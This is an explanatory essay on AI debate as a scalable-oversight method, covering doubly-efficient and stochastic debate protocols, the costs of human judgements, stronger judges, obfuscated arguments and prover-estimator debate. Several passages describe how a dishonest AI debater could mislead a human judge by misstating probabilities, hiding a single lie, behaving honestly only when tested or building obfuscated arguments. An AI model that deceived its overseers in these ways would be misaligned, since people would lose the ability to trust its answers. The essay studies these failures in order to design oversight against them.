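The motivating example for doubly-efficient debate is an AI system that drafts laws or contracts. Every passage matters, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay on the same work, adds the case of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York laws that gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed the laws did not realise how much power they were giving him, because only a few key phrases granted it. Expert lawyers would have to read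 an AI system's entire draft to catch such phrases, and do the same for every new draft it produced in training.

### Human judgement as an oracle

In the 2018 model, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm that represents a person, so we can't count how often anyone consults that person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues separated the algorithm from the person. Their judge is a simple program that applies the rules of the debate and can ask a human-judgement oracle yes-or-no questions, each a string of l bits. The oracle can also stand for other outside sources, such as search results or sensor readings.

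The debaters argue about the output of a program, M. In the paper's example, M is the plan that a researcher gives an AI system to find out whether caffeine helps college students learn:

1. Search for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
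3. Combine the results using a random-effects model, a statistical method that allows the true effect to differ between studies.
4. Use meta-regression to measure where the differences between studies come from.

Software can do the statistics, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgement, so M has to query the oracle about each study. The right answer to the researcher's question is defined as M's output when the oracle answers every query.

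The judge consults the oracle by asking a real person, while a debater consults it by predicting from its training what a person would say. In the model, these predictions are assumed to be accurate, but the debater may not report them honestly. Predictions take no human time, so a training run uses only as many human judgements as the judge requests. After training, the two systems still debate but nobody consults a person, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

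### An honest debater with limited time

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the earlier assumption of unlimited computing power only for the dishonest debater, and require the honest debater to win in polynomial time. This formalizes the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

In their slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a debater who claims it can reverse the one-way function on which Bitcoin relies. The opponent does not need to understand the supposed method, only to supply a file of inputs and predict that the code will fail on at least one of them or take more than an hour. The judge runs the code, the code fails, and the opponent wins.

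The triple (P, V, q) describes the resources a protocol uses in this model. P is the honest debater's running time, V is the judge's running time, and q is the number of questions the judge asks the oracle. If the right answer is yes, an honest Alice must win with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. If it is no, Alice can win with probability at most s against an honest Bob, whatever she does. c must be above one half and s below it. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the honest debater can win every time, so c is 1 and s is 0.

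A protocol is doubly efficient if the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. The judge's time may grow at most linearly with the length of the task and of a single question. The number of questions should grow more slowly than the length of the task or, ideally, not at all.

Such a protocol makes honesty the better strategy even for a debater that can use only polynomial time. Training should therefore produce a system that argues for the right answer if it finds the best strategies, but the theorems do not show that it will find them.

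These requirements exclude many of the problems that the original model covers. M must finish within a polynomial number of steps, T, so a program that counts the primes below 2³⁰⁰ by testing each number no longer qualifies. A judge with enough time could also run M alone and put each of its questions to a person. Debate therefore doesn't let such a judge decide more problems, but it can reduce the number of human judgements from as many as T to a number that does not depend on T. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) likewise says that the value of these protocols lies in computations that the judge could not feasibly carry out alone.

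### One question at the end

The simplest doubly-efficient protocol is the 2018 halving debate about midpoints, applied to the run of M. The judge checks the single step that is left at the end, and asks a person if that step is a question for the oracle. If M uses S bits of memory, the three costs are

(O(T log T), O(S log T), O(1)).

Here O(…) means "up to a constant factor", so O(1) is a fixed number of questions. In this protocol it is at most one.

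An honest Alice only has to run M once. An honest Bob reruns the first half of the disputed stretch each time, which takes T/2 steps, then T/4 and so on, for fewer than T steps in total. The factor log T covers tracking the position in M's memory. The judge looks at about log T states of S bits each, or about 20 states if M runs for a million steps.

In the best single-prover protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, the judge's running time is proportional to S² times a power of log T. The protocol also relies on methods that fail when the computation includes an oracle, so it could not handle the question about flawed studies.

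Cross-examination removes S from the judge's costs. As in the debate about circuits, Alice writes out the whole computation, here a transcript of M's run, and Bob names one step for the judge to check. The costs are

(O(T log T), O(l log T), O(1)).

Suppose Alice reports that a person would find no clear flaw in the 212th study, although a third of the students in the caffeine group dropped out. Bob names that entry. The judge sends the study to a person, who says it has a clear flaw, and Alice loses without anyone having to look at the other studies.

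A step of M, unlike a gate, may require the judge to read a long question. If a question has 10,000 bits and M runs for a billion steps, the judge needs a 30-bit address for each bit of the question. If M runs for a trillion steps, each address grows to 40 bits, but the question stays the same length and the judge still asks it only once.

If the researcher has no plan, she could ask the AI system to devise one, justify each step and carry it out. The plan and its justification are then a witness, like the proof in an NP problem, and M becomes a program that checks the justification and executes the plan. Alice announces the witness at the start, and the rest of the debate proceeds as before, with the same number of human judgements. This extends the result to any problem whose solutions people could check step by step, even if checking a solution directly would take thousands of judgements.

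The theorem does not count the work of finding the witness, because it assumes the honest debater already has it. If Bob wins, he has shown that Alice's plan was bad, but there may be a better plan that she did not find.

The witness also can't stay secret, since Bob and the judge both receive it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies debates in which only Alice has the witness, and proves that limits on hiding a witness from the judge in single-prover protocols also apply to debates with an efficient honest opponent. This could matter to a company that wants to prove a design is safe without revealing it.

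### When people disagree

In the model so far, everyone who looks at a study gives the same answer. In practice people disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also considered a stochastic oracle, which picks a person at random for each question and returns that person's answer. Each question has some probability of a yes, so M's output is also random. The answer to the whole task counts as yes if M outputs yes with probability above 2/3, and as no if that probability is below 1/3. The theorem covers only tasks that meet one of these conditions.

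Randomness gives a dishonest Alice a new way to cheat. She can misstate the probability of every answer by about 1/T, which is too little for anyone to notice at a single step. Over T steps, however, these errors can add up and change the verdict. The theorem therefore limits how sensitive M can be to small errors. M is K-Lipschitz if, for every possible change to the oracle,

change in the probability that M outputs yes < K × largest change in the probability of any one answer.

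Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast an average with a parity. Suppose M picks one person at random from a population of 1,000 and repeats that person's answer. M's probability of outputting yes is the population average, so if no individual probability changes by more than 0.1 percentage points, neither does M's. K is therefore about 1. Now suppose M asks all 1,000 people and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the report is wrong about 43% of the time, so K has to be at least 430. Smaller error rates push the required K towards 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that asking for a statistic that a single mistake can reverse is almost meaningless.

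For a K-Lipschitz program, the costs of their stochastic protocol are

(O(K²T log T), O(K² + l log T), O(K²)).

K is at most proportional to T, but the protocol saves human judgements only if K is well below the square root of T.

The most obvious version of the contract example fails this test. Suppose M asks one person about each of 1,000 clauses and rejects the contract if anyone objects. Even if people are almost certain to approve every good clause, K is about 1,000, so K² is about a million. A designer can fix this by rewriting M so that 101 people vote on each clause. If 90% of people would approve any good clause and 10% would approve any bad one, K falls below 4, because small changes in individual opinion hardly ever change the result of a vote. K² therefore falls by a factor of more than 60,000. The transcript has about 101 times as many answers, but Alice predicts them all.

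*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a related condition to do without Bob. It calls a computation robust if changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers never changes the output, and it constructs doubly-efficient protocols with a single prover for robust computations. Roughly, a prover defending a false output must lie about many answers, so random checks are likely to find a lie. If at least 1% of the answers have to be false, 500 random checks have a more than 99% chance of finding one.

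A program can have a low K without being robust. If the conclusion about caffeine depends on a single decisive study, K may be only 1, but a lone prover could hide one lie among thousands of true answers. Having Bob as an opponent helps here because he can point to that study.

### The stochastic protocol, step by step

Alice and Bob now go through the transcript in order, instead of Alice writing all of it before Bob replies. Suppose they reach a study whose control group looks doubtful, and M's next query is whether the study has a clear flaw.

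1. Alice states the probability that a randomly chosen person would say yes. She says 3/4.
2. A copy of Alice and a copy of Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1, without knowing the other's number.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the copies pick 0.62 and 0.71, the sum is 1.33 and the result is 0.33.
4. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, she records a yes, and otherwise a no. Since 0.33 is below 0.75, she records a flaw and M leaves the study out.
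5. Bob can accept the step or challenge it. If he accepts, the debate moves on to the next step.

If Bob challenges the step, the debate stops there. The judge asks many people whether the study has a clear flaw and calculates the share who say yes. Alice wins if this share is close enough to 3/4; otherwise, Bob wins. If Bob never challenges a step, the last entry in the transcript decides the debate.

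The random numbers prevent Alice from choosing the answers herself. Without them, she could state the correct probability for every study and then record a flaw in exactly the studies that contradict her conclusion. If one copy picks its number at random and independently of the other, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so Alice records a yes with exactly the probability she stated, even if the other copy is dishonest.

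So a majority of raters does not decide whether the study stays in. The chance that Alice would record no flaw was one in four, the same as if the researcher had asked one randomly chosen person. A researcher who prefers majority decisions has to write them into the plan, as in the contract example.

The honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5. Some of the remaining risk comes from M itself, which may give the wrong output up to a third of the time even without a debate. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, explained that the probability of success needs to exceed one half. One can then repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. About 130 debates are enough to raise a 60% chance of the right verdict to 99%.

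The five versions of the theorem have these costs, up to constant factors:

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, with S bits of memory | T log T | S log T | 1 |
| Cross-examination | T log T | l log T | 1 |
| Cross-examination with a witness | T log T | l log T | 1 |
| Stochastic, K-Lipschitz | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |
| Stochastic with a witness, K-Lipschitz | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

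### Twenty million judgements of one study

The constant factor in the stochastic protocol is very large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d to 150K, rounded up to a whole number, and have the judge collect

r = 192 d² log 100

judgements of the step that Bob challenges. The logarithm is the natural one, about 4.605. For K = 1, d is 150 and

r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

At ten minutes per judgement, this would take one person more than 1,600 years of full-time work. The researcher could have several people check every published study of caffeine with a tiny fraction of that work.

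The number is so large because the proof requires that Alice's misstatements shift the probability of M's final output by at most 1/150. To enforce this, the judge rules against Alice if the share of yeses differs from her figure by 1/(4d) or more, which is 1/600 for K = 1. In the example, the share has to be between 74.83% and 75.17%. The sample must be large enough to keep its own error below 1/1,200 with a probability of at least 98%. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many answers, as in an opinion poll.

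Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, would guarantee the same precision with 3.3 million judgements, a sixth as many. If the proof also allowed a shift of 1/20 instead of 1/150, about 59,000 judgements would be enough for one debate, though collecting that many on a single study would still be impractical. The larger shift would also lower the honest debater's guaranteed chance of winning from 60% to about 56%, so reaching 99% would take more debates.

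Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean. The Lean version has different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust those over the published ones. It takes its random numbers from an outside source instead of from copies of the debaters. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version proves the protocol correct but counts only oracle queries as time and does not cover memory. Irving described the result as fairly simple and the paper as "just a baby step".

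Better constants would not change how the number of human judgements grows. A plan with K = 2 needs about four times as many judgements as one with K = 1, but a plan that covers a million studies needs no more judgements than a plan that covers a thousand if K is the same.

The debaters have to be precise too. In the proof, an honest Alice estimates each probability from 192 d² log(100T) predicted judgements. For K = 1 and a plan of a million steps, that is about 80 million predictions per step, or 8 × 10¹³ in total. An AI system that could estimate the probability directly would not need to sample, but its estimate would have to be within a twelfth of a percentage point of the true value. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overstate how accurate AI systems are, and they leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

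### What a better judge changes

More computing power or reading time would help the judge little in these protocols. The judge reads a single question and the addresses of its bits, and only has to follow one step of M or count the answers to one question. The debaters do everything else. With more of either resource, the judge could run more of M alone, but the protocols are designed to make this unnecessary.

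Better human judgement can change which answer counts as right. Suppose ordinary raters see nothing wrong with trials in which many students dropped out of the caffeine group, while statisticians consider this a clear flaw. With ordinary raters, M keeps the trials and outputs yes, caffeine helps, so the honest debater argues for yes. With statisticians, M leaves the trials out and outputs no, so the honest debater argues for no. Both debates reach the right answer, because the theorem defines it as whatever M outputs with that group of raters.

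Replacing the raters with statisticians therefore changes the question to whether M would say yes with statisticians, which is probably closer to what the researcher wanted to know. The statisticians are no better at deciding whether M would say yes with ordinary raters, and may even be worse. The theorem gives the same guarantee in both cases, so it cannot show that one verdict is better than the other. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly describes formal analyses of debate as treating human judgements "as defining what is correct", but its own model lets the person carry out a check incorrectly. Studying what happens when the oracle itself is wrong requires a model of that sort.

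The theorem also assumes that the debaters and the judge have the same oracle, so a developer who brings in better raters would have to train the debaters to predict them before the guarantee applied again. If the debaters have learned to predict ordinary raters and the judge starts to consult statisticians, Alice may lose a challenge even though she reported her prediction honestly.

However, agreement among raters can reduce the number of judgements needed. In the contract example, 90% of people approved each good clause. If only 60% did, a shift of 10 percentage points would make every vote a toss-up, and the contract would almost certainly fail at least one of its 1,000 votes. K would have to be at least about 10, however many people voted, compared with less than 4 before, so the judge would need at least six times as many judgements. Training raters to apply the same standard could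 therefore save a lot of work. But K depends only on how much the raters agree, so it would be just as low if they all shared a misconception.

The main limitation of all these theorems is that M's run must break down into steps that people could check, and the debaters must write out every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare their protocols to process-based feedback, in which people supervise an AI system's reasoning as well as its final answer. An AI system that has learned from experience to recognise unreliable studies may be right without being able to produce reasoning that people could check. Even when a transcript exists in principle, it may be too long for any debater to write, since an honest Alice has to produce all T steps even if the judge needs to look at only one.

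## What a judge who can check larger steps adds

In a doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out her whole computation in steps that a person could check, and the number of steps depends on the person. A statistician may accept "too many students dropped out of this trial" as one step, while a layperson would first need a page on why missing students distort an average. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of an AI system that submits a large code change. Before such a debate, the system would have to document every piece of the code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

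### An oracle for the AI system

Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving's 2024 essay, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, extends the model to AI systems that reason in larger steps than people do. It keeps the human-judgement oracle, H, and adds a second oracle, D, which answers questions as the debaters would, using whatever they learned in training. Either oracle may reply "I don't know", but D can answer every question that H can, and some that H cannot.

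One such question might be "Is this study reliable?" Suppose an AI system that has read thousands of studies can tell at once that the answer is no. A person doesn't know, but can answer narrower questions, such as whether the totals in a table match its rows. The model assumes that some program can always reach D's answer by asking H only questions H can answer. The number of steps this program takes is the translation cost, c, which may grow with the length of the question. If c is 1,000, one step for the AI system becomes 1,000 steps for a person. A judge who can check larger steps has a lower c, and c would be 1 for a judge who could answer the original question directly.

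### What the Church-Turing thesis guarantees

Brown-Cohen and Irving defend this assumption with the extended Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Since the AI system's reasoning and human judgement are both computations, the human version of the reasoning should need at most polynomially more steps than the AI version.

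In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had still allowed for AI computations that run in polynomial time but have no human-checkable transcript of polynomial length. The thesis seems to rule these out, at least for AI systems on ordinary chips. (Quantum computers probably violate the thesis in its classical form, so some theorists state it for quantum Turing machines instead.)

A polynomial number of human steps can still be far too many. If n AI steps become n² human steps, a million AI steps become a trillion human steps. If they become n¹⁰⁰, a figure mentioned in the essay, ten AI steps become 10¹⁰⁰ human steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

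The thesis also guarantees only one kind of translation, a simulation of the AI system itself. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word or part of a word it produces. A person could check any one of them, but the full record would prove only that the model classifies the study as unreliable. That is enough in the two-oracle model, which assumes D's answers are correct, but it doesn't help a researcher who suspects that the AI system is mistaken. She needs a translation into reasons, and the thesis puts no limit on its length.

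### A plan with a thousand steps

Suppose a plan covers 1,000 studies, with one AI step per study, and c is 1,000. If Alice has to write everything out, the transcript has a million human steps. If the judge can check steps ten times larger, c falls to 100 and the transcript shrinks to 100,000 steps.

A change of rules can shorten it much further. In a recursive debate, Alice expands only the step that Bob disputes:

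1. Alice lists her verdict on each of the 1,000 studies.
2. Bob names one verdict that he says is wrong.
3. Alice writes out the 1,000 human steps behind that verdict.
4. Bob names one of those steps.
5. The judge checks it, asking a person at most one question.

Alice now writes 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 steps, or 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 for the judge who can check larger steps.

| Alice writes out | c = 1,000 | c = 100 | c = 1 |
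|---|---|---|---|
| every step in full | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| only the disputed step in full | 2,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

The better judge shortens the transcript by 900,000 steps without recursion but by only 900 with it. Recursion shortens the transcript by 998,000 steps with the weaker judge, by 98,900 with the better one, and not at all with a judge who can check AI steps directly. A stronger judge and recursion are therefore partial substitutes, since having one makes the other less valuable. With these numbers, recursion shortens the transcript more than the better judge does. To get it down to 2,000 steps without recursion, a judge would have to check steps 500 times larger than the weaker judge can.

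Larger steps reduce the debaters' work but not the judge's. The judge checks one step in every version, and a larger step may take longer to check. A patient judge could replace an expert one by working through ten small steps alone. That would take ten human judgements per debate instead of one, which may be worthwhile because the transcript would be 900,000 steps shorter.

Many arguments have more than two levels. In a recursive debate about the change to the program, the reviewing debater might claim that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding debater traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge then only has to check which version is running. An engineer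 who already knew how the library behaves in production could have settled the dispute at the library call, two replies earlier.

If each step expands into t smaller ones and there are k levels, Alice writes tᵏ steps in full but only k × t with recursion. For t = 1,000 and three levels, she writes a billion steps in full or 3,000 with recursion. If the judge can stop one level earlier, the full version shrinks from a billion steps to a million, but the recursive version shrinks only from 3,000 to 2,000.

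Training judges to stop earlier does not require changing the debate protocol. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the computation as a tree with questions to people at its tips. It treats training judges and choosing when to consult them as part of that computation. The protocol, which lets the judge skip most of the tree, is a separate part of the design, so better training would remove the lowest branches without changing it.

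### Ten rounds out of twenty

The halving protocol is a recursive debate in which every claim splits into two, so it gains little from a judge who can check larger steps. A computation of a million steps normally takes 20 halvings to reduce to a single step. If the judge can check about 1,000 consecutive steps at once, the debate can stop after ten halvings, which leave a segment of about that length. Each tenfold increase in the number of steps the judge can check saves about three halvings.

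Fewer rounds also give an honest debater fewer chances to make a mistake. If she makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, she gets through 20 rounds without one 82% of the time, and through 10 rounds 90% of the time. But she does not save much computation, because she still has to run all million steps to know the correct midpoints.

### When Bob has to guess

The totals for recursion assume that Bob knows which of the 1,000 verdicts is wrong. If neither debater can tell, Bob may dispute a correct verdict and lose.

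Picking at random works reasonably well if a false claim has to rest on many false verdicts. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) discusses a claim that is true if most papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support her. If her claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of finding an error by picking one at random. The debate then turns to that paper, and Alice may defend her verdict on it with a similar argument.

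With five such levels, a single debate guarantees only a 1 in 4⁵ chance (1 in 1,024) of catching her. To catch her 99% of the time, a designer would need about 4,700 debates, or about 1,200 if the judge can settle claims one level higher. Without debate, someone would have to check all 99⁵ claims at the lowest level, about 9.5 billion, or 96 million with the better judge. Removing a level therefore divides the number of checks by 99 without debate, but divides the number of debates by only four.

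Li and colleagues call the second factor ρ ("rho"). A debate with d levels needs about ρᵈ repetitions, and they proved that no protocol can do substantially better if human judgement is a black box. Their bound counts both the judge's questions and Bob's predictions of human answers.

The value of ρ depends on how the steps combine. If all 1,000 verdicts in Alice's plan have to be right, a single mistake could be in any of them, and ρ is 1,000. Bob may then have to make her expand every verdict, for a total of 1,001,000 steps, or 101,000 with the better judge. Recursion no longer reduces the total, and the better judge again saves 900,000 steps.

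### Words the judge does not know

So far, the weaker judge has needed only more steps. Sometimes the judge also lacks the concepts an argument uses. In the debate about functors, the judge could treat "functor" and "adjoint" as blanks and check only the form of the argument, which a computer can also do.

Irving and colleagues noted that Alice cannot keep such a debate going by rejecting one statement after another, because when she said at the start where the first mistake was, she accepted everything before it. But they expected readers to feel uneasy about the procedure. They did not know whether people are good at checking statements full of unfamiliar words, or whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw.

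Their own example shows how easily this could happen. One premise, that forgetful functors are unique, is too broad. A forgetful functor discards part of a mathematical structure. The whole numbers, for instance, form a ring, which has both addition and multiplication. One forgetful functor keeps only the addition and another keeps only the multiplication, and both turn rings into the same kind of simpler object. The example's conclusion still holds, because there is only one standard way to reduce a group to a plain set. A layperson who checks only the form of the argument can catch a bad inference but depends on the debaters to challenge a bad premise, and here neither debater did.

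Some evidence also suggests that small steps are harder to judge than they look. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. In the paper's model, splitting a review into small checks helps only if each check becomes easy enough to make up for the extra chances of error. A judge who can assess a larger part of an argument may therefore be more reliable as well as quicker, because less context is missing.

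### Long arguments and arguments nobody can state

Irving and colleagues also worried about methods of reasoning that people do not yet understand. They compared the problem to combining evidence, which a judge may be able to do correctly only if they understand probability.

In simple cases, a longer argument can replace the missing method. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy people. A statistician can apply Bayes' rule once to find the chance that someone who tests positive is ill. A judge who doesn't know the rule can count instead. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, about 89 test positive. So 9 of the 98 people who test positive are ill, or about 9%. Counting takes a few more steps, but each step is ordinary arithmetic.

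If no human knows a method, a debater would need either to give a translation like this or to convince the judge that the method is sound. Irving and colleagues thought a sufficiently sophisticated judge could overcome such difficulties under simple conditions, but perhaps not when AI systems rely on powerful informal reasoning.

In the two-oracle model, translating a long argument into questions that H can answer takes a large but finite amount of work, which a designer can reduce with a better judge or sometimes with recursion. An argument that nobody can express to the judge has no translation, because no set of questions that H can answer determines D's answer. Recursion doesn't help with such an argument, since every recursive debate has to end at a question that H can answer. The only remedy is to extend what H can answer, by teaching the judge or supplying new evidence.

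This may matter most for knowledge that AI systems learn from data. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI's advantage over people probably lies more in learned facts about the world than in raw computation. Its example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. If AlphaFold seems to solve problems that are intractable in general, the paper argues, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* likewise saw "I learnt this from many examples" as a central kind of argument for AI debaters.

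An AI system might have learned from a million past studies that a certain pattern in the data usually means a result will not hold up. If the debaters can produce the studies, together they form a long argument, and the judge can check any of them. If the debaters cannot produce them, the system may still be right, but neither debater can show the judge why.

The judge could instead test the system on studies whose results other researchers have already tried to repeat. A good score would show that the system is usually right, though a dishonest debater could answer honestly on the test and lie about the study in dispute. A laboratory can often measure a protein's shape directly. The oracle in these models can also stand for measurements, so a judge with access to a laboratory could settle a dispute about one of AlphaFold's predictions in a single step.

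## When neither debater can find the flaw

Recursion saves the debaters work only if Bob knows which step to dispute. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often prevent this with an obfuscated argument, which both debaters know is flawed but neither can feasibly find the flaw in.

### A number with hidden factors

A computer can show that a number is composite, meaning not prime, without finding any of its factors. For every odd prime p, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is composite, but this calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Refined versions of the test are fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Factoring such numbers seems to be far harder, and RSA encryption relies on that difficulty.

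Barnes and Christiano illustrated obfuscation with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. A composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, here about 1.6 × 10³⁰⁸. Alice splits the numbers up to the square root into two intervals and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that one of these claims is false, but he doesn't know which. If he could reliably tell, about 1,024 halvings would lead him to the factor. If he guesses every time, his chance of reaching it is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. If the debate ends at any other number, the judge does one division, finds a remainder and rules for Alice.

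Alice does not know where the factor is either. She only has to name a midpoint in each round, so making the argument takes her almost no computation.

Cross-examination does not help Bob, because copies of Alice answer "no factor" for every interval and her account is consistent. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem, because Alice would have to write out about 10³⁰⁸ divisions, which she could not finish. Obfuscation is therefore a problem for protocols that leave most of an argument unwritten, which are also the ones that save the most work.

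Bob can offer his own argument, a proof that the primality test is correct. Alice can reply, as Bob does about her argument, that some step must be wrong, though she does not know which. Any step the judge checks in Bob's proof will be right, but so will almost any step in Alice's argument. Barnes and Christiano did not expect debate to fail in this particular case, because Bob could probably convince the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor.

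They also gave a recipe for defending any false statement F. Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". For example, suppose F is "91 is prime" and A is "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is even". The second claim is false if the digit is even, and the first is false if it is odd. Alice can then split each claim again. To defend A, she picks another unsettled statement B and claims "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A' is true, then A is true". If A is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and which one depends on B. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

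No judge would accept digits of pi as evidence about 91. In a realistic debate, Alice chooses claims that sound relevant, that are probably true if her answer is right, and that have about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have only polynomial time, one can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a verifier that can toss coins. This class is much smaller than PSPACE or NEXP, the classes that debate can reach in theory when debaters have unlimited time.

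### Icebergs and train tracks

The problem first appeared in the OpenAI experiments with human debaters. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for the wrong answer to every physics question they were studying, even with cross-examination in the rules. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of smaller questions, and the early branches don't show at all which half contains the mistake.

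Honest arguments were also long, and an error in any step could undermine them. Barnes and Christiano drew parts of two honest trees for comparison. With less than half of each tree expanded, there were already about 30 claims. The largest disagreement about a final claim was between probabilities of nearly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge. If 30 independent steps must all hold and each is 99% certain, the conclusion is only 74% certain.

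These examples show that people can build such arguments, but not how often the arguments would succeed. Barnes and Christiano gave no success rates, and a commenter who asked whether other experts could find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

### What a stronger judge would change

A judge who can test primality directly settles the question about RSA-2048 in a single step, before Alice splits anything, so there is no argument to obfuscate.

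A judge who is only better at checking intervals gains very little, because neither debater can point to the interval that contains the flaw. Suppose the judge can search a trillion consecutive numbers at once instead of testing one. The debate ends about 40 halvings earlier, but Bob's chance of reaching the factor by guessing rises only from 1 in 10³⁰⁸ to 1 in 10²⁹⁶. Reading a million intervals instead of one would help just as little.

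Another useful skill is recognising when a debater would have found a flaw if there had been one. A judge with this skill would trust the proof of the primality test and give little weight to Alice's intervals. Barnes and Christiano treat an argument as a problem only if the honest debater cannot convey this difference to the judge. In physics, the honest debater's only reason may be a sense, gained from experience, that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean. An experienced physicist might share that sense, but the judges in the experiments were unlikely to. Barnes and Christiano selected people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

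### A number whose factors Bob knows

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a rule change that would expose Alice's ignorance. Bob multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a particular interval. If he has put a factor there and she says no, he can continue the debate on that question and win by producing the secret factor, called a trapdoor.

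The method works only if Bob can create questions with trapdoors and Alice cannot tell them from the questions that come up in the debate. Neither condition always holds. With a cryptographic hash function, for example, nobody can feasibly work backwards from an output to an input that produces it. If the question is whether some input gives one fixed output, Bob cannot plant an answer, because he would have to find such an input. If the target output is part of the question, he can pick an input first, compute its output and use that as the target.

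A commenter pointed out that Alice could answer "I don't know" to the planted question. Under the proposed rules, Bob must then still choose one of her original claims. Brown-Cohen and Irving replied that her answer could count against her only if the two questions were provably similar in difficulty, and that they did not know how to formalise this.

### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare Bob to someone reviewing a program whose author has put everything into one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the author knows where. The reviewer can still estimate how likely each part is to be wrong.

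Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the right answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or a no at random with Bob's probability, and Alice receives a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right.
3. She breaks the question into q smaller ones, whose answers determine the answer to the larger one by an agreed rule.
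4. Bob gives a probability for each smaller question in turn. The protocol draws an answer with that probability before he goes on to the next, so his later estimates can depend on earlier draws.
5. The protocol combines the drawn answers. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
6. She picks the smaller question on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and they return to step 2.
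7. After d rounds of splitting, a person answers the one question that is left, and this answer takes the place of the combined draw.

Count the rounds down from d to 0, so that the person answers in round 0. Alice's reward in round k is

rᵏ × a × (outcome − p).

Here p is Bob's earlier probability, the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob receives the negative of her reward in each of these rounds. Because r is less than 1, the stakes grow as the debate goes on, starting with an opening reward of rᵈ⁺¹.

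Suppose r is 1/80, there is one round of splitting, and the right answer is yes. Alice says yes, but Bob gives it only 20%. She says this is too low and offers three pieces of evidence, any two of which are enough. If Bob honestly gives each piece 95%, the combined answer is almost always yes, which contradicts his 20%, and Alice gains about 0.01 on average. He can avoid this contradiction by giving each piece only 30%, since at least two of the three then hold about 22% of the time. But Alice can then pick one piece, say that 30% is too low, and gain 0.7 when the person confirms the evidence. Bob therefore loses more by postponing the correction.

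Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the numbers up to its square root into ten intervals, each equally likely to contain the factor as far as either debater can tell. Bob gives the first interval a 10% chance of containing it. If that draw comes out negative, he gives the second a one in nine chance, and so on. If the first nine draws are all negative, he gives the last interval a 100% chance. The draws therefore always place the factor in one of the intervals, which agrees with his opening estimate that the number has no chance of being prime.

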